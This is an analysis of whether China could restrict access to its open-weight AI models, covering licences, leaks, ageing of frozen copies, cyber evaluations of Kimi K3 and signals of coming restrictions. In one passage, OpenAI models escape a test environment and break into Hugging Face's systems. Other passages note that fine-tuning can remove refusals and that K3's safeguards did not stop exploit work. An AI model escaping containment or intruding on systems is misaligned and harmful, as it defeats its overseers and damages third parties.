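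Many copies differ from the original because users often compress a model by rounding each weight to fewer bits, though it loses some accuracy. A compressed copy has a different checksum, so a platform that searched only for exact copies would miss it. Moonshot had already compressed K3 to about 4.5 bits per weight (2.8 trillion weights in 1.56 terabytes), while many older models use 16. At two bits per weight, K3 would shrink to 700 gigabytes.

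Derivatives are even harder to trace. Cheung and Wang cite a US congressional commission's March 2026 count of more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face. Alibaba's figure is three times as high, perhaps because it is more recent or includes other sites. Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Qwen. At the Chinese court's roundtable in May, the scholar Gu Lingyun worried that once people have modified the files and passed them along, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went.

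People can also run a copy of a model without its developer's knowledge. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards interfered because the work involved real attack commands. Uren (2026) recounts in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the company then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours. Z.ai did not have to approve this use and could not have prevented it.

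### Deleting the original and pressing the hosts

Beijing could order a developer to delete the weights from its Hugging Face page, and the developer would surely comply, but this would achieve little once other people had copied the files. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 under the Apache licence, then withdrew it within about a day because they had skipped a required safety test. People who had already copied the files uploaded them again, and hosting companies went on selling access to the model. Deletion might work for a model that few people had noticed, or in the first hour or two after a release.

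Hugging Face would be hard to pressure. Mainland China has blocked the American site since 2023, so Beijing can't threaten to take away its Chinese audience. A developer could request a copy's removal under American copyright law, which encourages websites to remove material when the copyright owner complains. But the developer would have to state in good faith that the copy was unauthorised, which is difficult when its own licence lets everyone make copies. The uploader could also object, and the site could then restore the copy unless the developer went to court.

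Some foreign hosts are more exposed to pressure from Beijing. Nvidia, for example, hosts DeepSeek's V4-Pro and cares about its chip sales in China. Beijing might persuade such a company to drop a model, but the model's users would then probably move to a host with no business in China.

The US government has more power over these hosts than the Chinese government does. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) says the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order in the summer of 2026 that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. But Sharma, a law professor, doubts that the United States could lawfully ban downloads, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted applies to the government's own purchases. A Chinese ministry has little chance of stopping Americans from downloading a file if their own government might not be able to.

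### What the licences allow

DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets "any person obtaining a copy" use, modify, distribute and sell the software, as long as they keep the copyright notice (Open Source Initiative, *The MIT License*). The licence has no territorial limit, end date or termination clause.

The licence does not say that the permission is irrevocable. In some legal systems, an owner can withdraw a permission it gave for free. A company that had built a business on the model could argue that it had relied on the licence and met its one condition. The company's argument seems stronger, but courts have rarely had to decide this question.

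Alibaba releases many smaller Qwen models under the Apache licence. In SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), the copyright grant is "perpetual, worldwide" and "irrevocable". A user who files a lawsuit claiming that the work infringes a patent loses the patent licence but keeps the copyright licence. A developer that has released a model under the Apache licence can choose stricter terms for its next model, but the old terms still apply to copies of the old one.

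Custom licences give the developer more control. Under a licence MiniMax has used for one of its models, a user who sues anyone over intellectual property in the model loses all rights the licence grants. Moonshot has tightened its terms in stages. Its licence for Kimi K2, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, repeated the MIT permission and added only that very large commercial users must display the model's name. For K3, a company that sells access to the model and has more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement. The newsletter Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

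The K3 clause gives Beijing a means of control that it does not have over DeepSeek's models. Officials could tell Moonshot to stop signing agreements with foreign hosts, or to let existing ones expire. A large host that kept offering K3 would then be doing so without permission. A company that ran K3 only for its own staff would be unaffected, because it needs no agreement.

To stop a host that ignored the licence, Moonshot would have to sue, probably in the host's own country. In the United States, it could claim breach of contract or copyright infringement. Whether anyone owns a copyright in weights is unsettled, since American law protects human authorship and an automated process produces the weights. Even so, the case would be an ordinary private dispute.

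The Chinese government would have a much weaker case if it sued in its own name, because courts generally do not enforce another country's public law, including its export controls. DeepSeek would also do badly in a suit against someone hosting V4-Pro. Its best argument might be that the licence was void because its own release had broken Chinese export rules, but an American judge would have little reason to penalise the host for DeepSeek's violation.

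### Updates and support

A developer can still stop answering technical questions and withhold its next model. Ending support alone would not do much damage, because the weights need no maintenance and independent programmers write much of the software that runs them.

Support matters more to a customer that has bought a whole system from China. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" project that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma argues that such customers depend less on the weights than on the chips, cloud services and trained engineers around them. Beijing could interrupt the supply of parts or cloud services to these customers, but not to a host in Chicago that ran the model on Nvidia chips.

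### The American order on Fable and Mythos

The US government's June 2026 order against foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on 12 June, the day the company received the order, disputed the government's reasons but confirmed that both models would go offline for every customer. Anthropic said Fable had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

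The government then exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos on 26 June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable stayed under the full requirement until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored global access on 1 July. Washington could shut everyone out, readmit selected organisations and then readmit everyone else within 19 days because every user depended on weights that Anthropic controlled.

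Beijing could try something similar with closed models such as Qwen4-Max and GLM-5.4. If Beijing gave DeepSeek the same order for V4-Pro, DeepSeek could shut down its own API, but customers could switch to another host, often by changing only an address and a password in their software.

The US Commerce Department treated remote use of a model as an export, which Mayer Brown calls novel and contrary to three of the department's earlier advisory opinions. This broad definition covered a kind of use that is technically easy to control. The October draft does not treat remote use as an export, so Beijing would need another basis to cut off an online service, such as an informal instruction to the company.

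### Releasing weights only inside China

Officials could allow developers to release weights only to Chinese users, as a middle option between publishing a model worldwide and keeping it closed. Chinese companies and universities could still run the model on their own machines, while foreigners would at most get hosted access.

Chinese platforms already have to verify their users' identities, usually through a phone number linked to an identity document. ModelScope, Alibaba's download site, could therefore limit a model to verified users in China and record every download. It could also limit access to organisations and require a named person to be responsible for each copy. These checks would stop most casual downloads from abroad, but they wouldn't stop a foreigner who borrowed a Chinese account, or an employee at a foreign company's Shanghai office who sent the files to headquarters.

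To limit a release to China, developers would have to replace their usual licences with a custom one that barred use and transfer abroad. The MIT licence grants permission to any "person obtaining a copy", so if DeepSeek released a model under it on ModelScope and someone smuggled a copy to Chicago, the recipient could claim permission to use it. The Apache licence is explicitly worldwide.

The chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who have the files. If each of *n* holders independently has a probability *p* of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is:

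1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 20 holders has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 2%. With 1,000 holders, it is 63%. Even over three months, about as long as some models remain their developer's newest, the chance with 1,000 holders is 22%. The 0.1% figure is only illustrative, and the risk varies greatly between holders. A state bank would guard the files more carefully than a student, but several of the bank's employees might be able to copy them.

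Model weights shared with a limited group have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta released its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the copies kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists were running compressed versions on laptops. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy.

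Mistral had hidden an identifying mark, or watermark, in its copy. A Chinese developer could give each recipient slightly different weights to trace any leak to its source. This would not retrieve the files, but a potential leaker would have to consider the punishment. The national security offence that officials reportedly discussed in July would add little control over open releases, but it would matter much more for leaks.

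A leaked copy would also be less useful to businesses than a published one. Large companies generally avoid software they have no right to use, and Nvidia would be unlikely to promote a stolen model. When LLaMA leaked, hobbyists and researchers experimented with it, but businesses had good reason to wait until July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed commercial use. A China-only release could therefore keep a model out of most foreign products even if the weights leaked. It would do less to stop criminals and intelligence services from using the model, because they disregard licences.

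The largest models have some further protection, because far fewer people could run a leaked copy than could run the original LLaMA. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to deploy such models on a scale that would threaten China's security.

### How a frozen copy ages

If Beijing stopped all new open releases, foreigners could keep using the models they already had. Those models would work as before, but they would fall further behind the best closed models every month.

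*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index of AI capability. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the model had not changed and the gap grew by one day each day.

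The pace of progress determines how much those days matter. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the "time horizon" of the best models is doubling about every 3.6 months. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If a model's lag on Raschka's index carried over to the time horizon, and doubling continued at that rate, the best closed model could handle tasks longer than the frozen copy's by a factor of

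2^(months behind ÷ 3.6)

For K3.1 Pro, with no newer open model to replace it, this gives:

| Date | How far the copy is behind | Task length of the best closed model, relative to the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2026 | 64 days | 1.5 times |
| 3 December 2026 | 93 days | 1.8 times |
| 23 February 2027 | 175 days | 3 times |
| 4 November 2027 | 429 days | 15 times |

A year without new releases would turn the published models' modest disadvantage into a large one, at least for long software tasks. A programmer with access to a newer model would probably keep the old one only for simple or confidential work.

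The last two rows depend on progress continuing at its recent pace, which is far from certain. An assessment of Anthropic by METR, the research organisation where Kinniment and colleagues work, found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range about 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI improving AI). At twice the pace, a one-year freeze now leaves foreign users as far behind as a two-year freeze would have in that earlier period.

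The starting gap is also uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found gaps of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public but 8 to 10 months on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare their models for public questions. If that pattern still holds, Raschka's figures make the Chinese models look better than they are. A larger starting gap would make every row of the table worse for foreign users, but the copy would still fall one more day behind each day.

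### What limits the effect of a freeze

A frozen copy of a model falls behind newer models before it stops being useful. A model that translates invoices well today will translate them equally well in 2028, and for less money as chips get cheaper. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, says that costs fall enormously once an open model can do a given task, while closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A freeze would do the most harm to users who need models for those new tasks.

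It would also do little about misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was already four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking skills, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. But a criminal only needs a model good enough to break into a poorly defended company, not the best one available. Their copy of GLM-5.3 becomes less dangerous only as defenders fix the flaws it can find.

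Foreigners can also keep training the old weights. They can add recent information, or use reinforcement learning to improve the model at programming or mathematics. Many Chinese labs started this way. Meinhardt and colleagues write that these labs first built on Meta's Llama and its architecture, and that DeepSeek released R1 little more than two years after ChatGPT appeared. But DeepSeek caught up by training its own base model, which shows the limits of training someone else's weights further. A foreign company with enough chips and expertise to train its own base model could stop using Chinese weights.

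Most users would find it easier to switch to another open model. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, has released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters (Dubach, *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*). Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December. By Raschka's measure, it was the best American open model, but it was 175 days behind the closed frontier at release.

Ergo gives a rough limit on how far a complete freeze could set users back. If new American open models kept arriving 175 days behind the frontier, one would match K3.1 Pro around 23 February 2027, and users could then switch. Their new models would be 175 days behind the frontier at release, compared with 64 days for K3.1 Pro and 95 days for Kimi K3. The freeze would therefore set users back about 80 to 110 days, and the gap would not keep growing as it does in the table.

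A freeze would have even this effect only if every leading Chinese developer stopped publishing. If Alibaba and Z.ai kept their weights closed but Moonshot released another model 64 days behind the frontier, foreign users would catch up again.

The estimate also assumes that American companies keep releasing strong open models. Sharma wrote in September that American labs treated them as a side project. Ergo is some evidence against that, but Amazon may have less reason to give away its next model if it no longer has to compete with free Chinese ones. Switching also takes work for anyone who has fine-tuned a model or built software around it. Sharma thinks the amount of work is still small, since a ministry could retrain on an American model within a few months, and the main regional models in Southeast Asia already mix American and Chinese bases. If their developers came to rely on Chinese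 bases alone, Beijing could harm them more by withholding the next release.

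## Why Beijing has allowed open releases and what could change that

A complete freeze on new open releases might set foreign users back only three or four months, and Beijing would give up a good deal to impose it. Webster points out that the government could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 before release, so officials evidently did not see them as an unacceptable risk. In the Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke similarly wrote that Beijing was using the October draft to show that it could shut off the flow of models, but was not doing so.

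### What Beijing gains

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a US congressional commission, puts AI investment in 2025 at $350 billion or more for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together, and at less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies. It also mentions a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion for China, which would make the ratio less than four to one instead of about nine to one.

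Open weights let developers share some of the work. ByteDance, for example, fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write video captions, and the result was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. ByteDance did not have to pay for the underlying training again. Outsiders help less with the most expensive part, however. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, said in 2025 that publishing weights does not improve the base model but can bring in customers who build on it, according to Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*

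Official texts support openness in general. The government's 2017 AI plan encouraged open-source platforms, and the State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025 list both "open sharing" and "secure and controllable" as principles. *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2026), by the state research institute CAICT, calls the open-source ecosystem a key force in spreading the technology. The more specific claim that foreign developers make up for China's shortage of chips comes from analysts. Luong does not settle whether China chose openness or had little alternative.

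Open models also help Chinese chipmakers, because engineers can tune chips and software to a model that many people already use. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. When DeepSeek released V4 the following spring, Sharma reports that eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on the first day. To do that, they must have had the files, or at least detailed specifications, before the public did. Chipmakers could get the same help through a private arrangement, so this benefit does not depend on letting foreigners download the weights.

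The same is true of government and military use. Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing values open weights because officials, banks and the armed forces can run a model offline and fine-tune it on classified data. They cite the Chinese scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, who point out that even a domestic provider of a closed model could cut off its users. American analysts writing in Just Security (2026) say that the Chinese military has adopted these models. But Beijing could ban foreign downloads and still give the weights to the military and every ministry.

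To gain influence in developing countries, China needs models that foreigners can use. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) counts all of them, including Russia, as part of the Global South. The official summary in China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions cooperation, governance and benefits for all humanity, but doesn't promise anyone access to models. Cheung and Wang infer that model access is the main thing China brings to the organisation, much as it brought money to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank a decade earlier.

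Zhang is more open about what China might get in return, and expects countries that take Chinese models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Sharma compares this with telecoms. In 2006 the Chinese equipment maker ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit for a national network, and Ethiopia later took years to recover its bargaining power and needed a second Chinese supplier to do so. An open model creates a weaker tie, because a downloaded copy keeps working whatever Beijing does. But a government worried about being cut off might refuse a closed model altogether.

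Washington strengthened that worry in June. The day after the US government restricted Anthropic's models, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders, and a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, according to Lawfare. Training a model takes longer than that, so the US order cannot have caused this work, but it gave Z.ai a selling point that the company would lose if Beijing imposed a similar order.

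Cheap open models may also make it harder for American companies to charge high prices and pay for their next models. Luong reports that in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored 47 on the same index of ability. Webster says Beijing might welcome this pressure, as do Kotasthane and colleagues. Open releases do create the pressure, but there is little evidence that officials intend it, and Kotasthane and colleagues acknowledge that American labs can still charge premium prices.

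### Xi's speech

Ten days after Reuters reported the talks about restricting access, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the first of four "observations", he urged countries to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, official English text). In the second, he called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

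Newspapers including the Wall Street Journal took the first passage as an endorsement of open models. Alibaba announced two days later that Qwen3.8 would be open. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China also thought that China was not ready to give up open source, but she expected tighter regulation and more testing before release.

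Others read less into it. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out in the institute's *AI Under Heaven* that "open source and openness" (开源开放) is a four-character slogan from the 2017 AI plan. It covers many kinds of sharing, and the state news agency Xinhua used it in March 2026 for chip architecture. Webster adds that the plan's drafters could not have had large language models in mind in 2017, and that Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security without saying which should take priority.

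The wording favours the cautious reading. Xi mentioned open source once, in a list, and did not mention weights or the most advanced models. The sentence was a recommendation to all countries, while Xi's specific promises were about other things, such as 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Later in the speech, Xi also called for better measures against "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that this was Xi's first known use of the phrase about AI. Arcesati thought it unclear whether the talk of export controls came from fear of unpredictable AI or of losing technology to foreigners.

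Officials do not seem to have treated the matter as settled. Four days after the speech, the Financial Times reported that regulators were still consulting companies about limits on downloads. In October, the commerce ministry proposed requiring licences but promised to grant them automatically. This is close to Webster's earlier description of an unresolved tension that officials would have to settle case by case.

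The speech did make it more awkward for Beijing to withhold models on vague security grounds. Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". He was presumably criticizing American chip controls, but other governments could quote the remark back to Beijing.

### Dissent at home

Webster (17 August 2026) considers four things that might turn Beijing against open releases. One is that dissidents could use open models to evade censorship and organise. Webster thinks this is unlikely to change Beijing's position, because dissidents would still have to reach an audience through Chinese platforms that verify identities and monitor posts. Developers also train political limits into the models, which Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes as increasingly common.

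Users can remove these limits. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, the American company Perplexity published a version it had trained to answer questions the original avoided, such as those about the Tiananmen massacre. In the almost two years since, Chinese developers have kept publishing stronger models. If this kind of use were officials' main fear, they would probably have acted by now.

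They have concentrated on online services instead. Under rules in force since 15 July 2026, platforms must submit a security assessment if they host personalised chatbots with more than 100,000 monthly users. ASPI reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stopped letting users create such chatbots before the rules took effect. Export controls would be a strange response to dissent, because they would keep the weights from foreigners but leave them available in China. Officials who feared dissidents would have more reason to restrict who in China may hold a powerful model.

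### Cyberattacks

Webster thinks it is entirely possible that cyber risks will lead to restrictions. The best public evidence on Kimi K3 is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the British and American governments' AI testing institutes first published on 23 July, four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights.

In one test, ExploitBench, the institutes gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model had to turn each flaw into a working attack and scored points for the stages it reached. At the most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, an attacker can run any program on the target. The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The average for the leading American models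 on ExploitBench is from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

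K3 was clearly behind, and the comparison may understate its disadvantage in one respect, because the institutes had to estimate K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone and V8 is only one kind of target. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking the network.

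The single complete attack still matters. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate were 10% and attempts were independent, someone who made 22 attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²²). Repeated attempts would be riskier against a real company than in the simulated network, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended systems by itself once someone has given it a way in.

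Beijing has allowed open releases of Chinese models' weights. Webster argues that one more capable model may not change China's position much, since China was already vulnerable to foreign spies and saboteurs, and attackers need skill and resources as well as a model. But Webster asks whether officials would be as relaxed about a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos.

Eleven days later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. No official is known to have tried to stop the release. Seven weeks after that, the ministry proposed restricting technology for finding software flaws. Beijing seems to take the cyber risk seriously, but so far it has proposed licensing rather than a ban.

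An actual attack could do more than a test score to change Beijing's willingness to allow open releases. Schaefer said on the Trivium China Podcast that other countries would blame China if someone used a Chinese model against them, and that a model could also be used against China's own infrastructure. Webster compares the possible recriminations to those over Covid. The developer could not withdraw an open model after an attack. It could only help victims defend themselves, which would do little for China's reputation.

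### Biological and chemical weapons

There is much less public evidence on whether Chinese models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The British and American institutes tested K3 only on cyber tasks, so their results do not cover this danger.

Webster thinks a convincing demonstration, even in a laboratory, could lead to new controls. Instead of banning open releases, officials could require developers to leave dangerous material out of the training data or to train the model to refuse certain requests. China already regulates several stages of a model's development, from its training data to the finished online service, so it has a framework for such requirements.

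These measures protect an open model less well than a closed one, because users can remove refusals by fine-tuning. Removing the dangerous material from the training data should be harder to undo, because a user would have to find the material and train the model on it. A determined group with some expertise might manage that, and the developer would not know.

This risk is therefore the strongest reason to ban the publication of particular weights. Huang Li's proposed list would impose such a ban, but the October draft's main tests could miss a mid-sized model that is unusually good at chemistry.

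### Letting the Americans go first

Several Chinese experts told Webster that if AI produces unexpected dangers, American companies will probably encounter them first, because their models are more advanced. Beijing could then block the next open release or require a specific fix. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Chinese officials could study the incident without having suffered it.

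The advantage shrinks as Chinese models catch up. Webster puts their lag behind American models at roughly six months. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, it was 64 days behind by Raschka's measure, about as long as a licence review under the ordinary procedure. Officials would have to notice a problem with an American model, understand it and act on it in that time. They could have more time if the true gap is larger than the index shows, as the private tests suggest.

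Beijing would also learn little about the dangers specific to open weights by watching American companies. Those companies keep most of their strongest models closed, so they can monitor customers and block the ones who misuse a model. If criminals remove a strong model's safeguards and run it on their own machines, they will probably use the best open model first, and that model is usually Chinese.

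### How soon Beijing might restrict releases

In July, researchers quoted in the South China Morning Post thought that more capable models could soon force a decision on open releases (Shen, 2026). Mark Witzke, a researcher on US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, said that as open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Mythos, China may "find them to be too dangerous to be released, especially in open form". The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) adds that officials have no reliable way to measure dangerous capabilities and could mistakenly allow a release that they could not undo.

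Chinese leaders do seem to pay more attention to safety as their models improve. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that the leadership regarded the safety of the models themselves as a distant concern while China lagged, but that Xi had given the subject unusual prominence in July. But capability alone has not yet led to a ban. GLM-5.3 came near the level Witzke was worried about, at least in cyber tasks, and anyone can download it.

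The Z.ai engineer who spoke to Cheung and Wang saw less reason to worry, because few people have the hardware to run the largest models on a threatening scale. The United States, the one rival with that hardware, already has stronger models. Webster, discussing dissidents, similarly notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity.

This argument is good for an organisation that wants to serve thousands of users or run thousands of attacks at once, but weaker for a small group with one target. K3's files would fit on two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each. If each chip rented for $4 an hour, the group could rent both servers for $64 an hour instead of buying them. It could also pay a third-party host by the token. The institutes allowed K3 up to 100 million tokens for each network attack. That many tokens would cost about $5.50 at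 DeepSeek's off-peak prices for V4.1 Flash, assuming the same mix of stored and new tokens as earlier. Even at fifty times that price, an attempt would cost about $275.

Smaller models weaken the hardware argument further. GLM-5.3 can fit on two H200s when compressed, and it is better at hacking than many larger models. The argument explains why officials might accept the release of a giant model whose dangers depend on scale, but it offers little reassurance about a small model that is good at one dangerous task. The engineer also worked for a company that publishes weights, and so had an interest in the answer.

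Kotasthane and colleagues look at economic changes that could make restriction more attractive. They expect Beijing to wait until three conditions hold:

- A few large companies dominate the Chinese market, so officials can coordinate them.
- Foreign customers depend so heavily on Chinese cloud services that they would find it expensive to leave.
- Developers elsewhere publish enough good models to keep American prices down without China's help.

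On this basis they expected gradual restrictions to begin around late 2028.

The first condition may matter less than Kotasthane and colleagues suggest. Hundreds of companies have registered models in China, but only a handful can train one that would meet the October draft's thresholds, and officials met several of those companies in the summer. The second condition is still some way off, as the same researchers acknowledge, because users can switch models fairly easily. If others publish good models, as in the third condition, Beijing loses less by stopping open releases, but it also gains less power over foreigners, who can switch to those models.

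Kotasthane and colleagues compare models with solar panels, whose export China never restricted because its manufacturers depended on selling them everywhere. The October announcement, however, lists solar technologies among the 40 that China would control, so it would keep selling panels while restricting some of the knowledge needed to make them. The nearest AI equivalent to selling panels is selling access through an API. An open release gives the customer the product and much of the technology in the same files, so Beijing can separate the two only by withholding the weights.

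Beijing could hold back a model's weights for a limited time. Schaefer guessed in July that foreigners might get immediate online access to a new model but have to wait for its weights until it passed a security assessment. Kotasthane and colleagues imagine a six-month delay. Developers would earn more from their APIs in the meantime, and officials could watch for problems while the model could still be switched off.

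A six-month delay would probably be too long if Beijing also wanted Chinese models to remain the best open ones. If American companies keep publishing models like Amazon's Ergo, Beijing could delay a model like K3.1 Pro by only about 110 days before foreigners had an American alternative just as close to the frontier. That figure is the difference between how far the two models lagged behind the frontier when they were released.

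## Signals that restrictions are coming

Since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, observers have speculated that Beijing would eventually make Chinese companies close their models, but Webster notes that the open releases continued. Cheung and Wang report that on 17 July 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed open weights for a model as capable as Kimi K3. Ten days later, anyone could download the model. Webster compares the question of when China will ban open releases to the one American political scientists kept asking about when a richer China would become a democracy.

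Since the summer, however, the government has been preparing a way to restrict access to models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) noted on 8 July that no Chinese regulation gave officials a standard way to block a model before its release or to decide who could have it. The October draft would provide one. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) did not expect open models to disappear but advised readers not to take future releases for granted.

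If officials do start using the new powers, outsiders may find it hard to tell, because companies also withhold weights for their own reasons.

### A flagship sold only through an API

Suppose a Chinese developer launches its best model through an API and does not publish the weights. How much this reveals depends on how likely the company was to do the same without official pressure. Bayes' rule expresses this in numbers:

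odds of pressure after the launch = odds before × (chance of a closed launch under pressure ÷ chance of a closed launch without pressure)

We assume a prior probability of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) that officials have pressured the company, and a 90% chance that a company under pressure would keep its model closed. The chance that a company would do so without pressure varies by company.

Alibaba kept every Max model closed until August 2026 and has opened only one since, so it might have a 70% chance of keeping a new one closed even without pressure. In that case, a closed Max model would raise the probability of pressure only from 20% to 24%. Z.ai has published its recent flagships but also has subscribers to serve. If its chance of a closed launch without pressure is 30%, a closed flagship would raise the probability of pressure to 43%. DeepSeek has built its reputation on open weights, so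 its chance might be 5%, and a closed flagship would raise the probability of pressure to 82%. These inputs are all guesses, but the three companies would stay in the same order even if the inputs changed by fairly large amounts.

Qwen4-Max is weak evidence of a restriction because Alibaba may have kept it closed to protect API revenue. The company's internal dispute over that revenue began months before the reported talks with officials, and Cheung and Wang say the dispute may have contributed to the departure of the cloud business's chief technology officer. Alibaba has published a small Qwen4 model while keeping the large one closed, but either the revenue motive or a restriction could explain this, since the draft's size and compute thresholds would also exempt small models.

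Knowing who gets the weights inside China would be more informative. A company protecting its API revenue has reason to withhold them from Chinese businesses too, because those businesses are also customers. If Alibaba supplied Qwen4-Max to banks in Shanghai to run on their own servers but refused a bank in Frankfurt offering the same price, export controls would be the more likely reason.

The launch of DeepSeek's V4.1-Pro should be more informative than Qwen4-Max's was, though the 5% estimate for the chance of a closed launch without pressure may already be too low. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek raised $15 billion in October from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL ahead of a stock-market listing. The new shareholders may want more revenue from the API. If they raised that chance to 20%, a closed V4.1-Pro would put the probability of pressure at 53%.

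### The signals in order

This table ranks the signals by how well each one separates a government restriction from a company's own decision, with the clearest first.

| Signal | What else could explain it | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials refuse a licence for an open release | Almost nothing | Cannot happen under the draft until the revised Catalogue takes effect |
| The final Catalogue bans large models, or the ministry drops automatic licences for open releases | No business reason, but the ministry may put the licences in a separate notice | Comments closed on 15 November; no final text known |
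| Developers give weights only to users in China | American sanctions, or a trial at home first | Alibaba published a small model openly on 4 December |
| A filing stays pending for weeks | Ordinary slowness | The two known filings took at most four working days |
| DeepSeek closes its flagship | Investors who want revenue | V4.1-Pro is not out |
| Several companies close flagships at once | Shared costs and chip shortages | Alibaba and Z.ai did so in November; Moonshot did not |
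| The wait for weights grows | Safety work, or a period of exclusive API sales | No clear change since the draft |
| Official wording turns against open releases | A change of slogan | State media still say that exports can continue |
| Someone traces a serious attack to a Chinese model | Companies may close their models on their own | One worrying test result, but no known victim |
| Alibaba closes a Max model | Its usual practice | Happened on 16 November |

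### Decisions that only officials can make

A refused licence would be the clearest signal, but outsiders might not hear of it. MiniMax and Z.ai are listed in Hong Kong, where companies must disclose news likely to move their share price significantly, and MiniMax has already used the exchange to announce a registration. DeepSeek has no such duty and could keep a refusal private for months.

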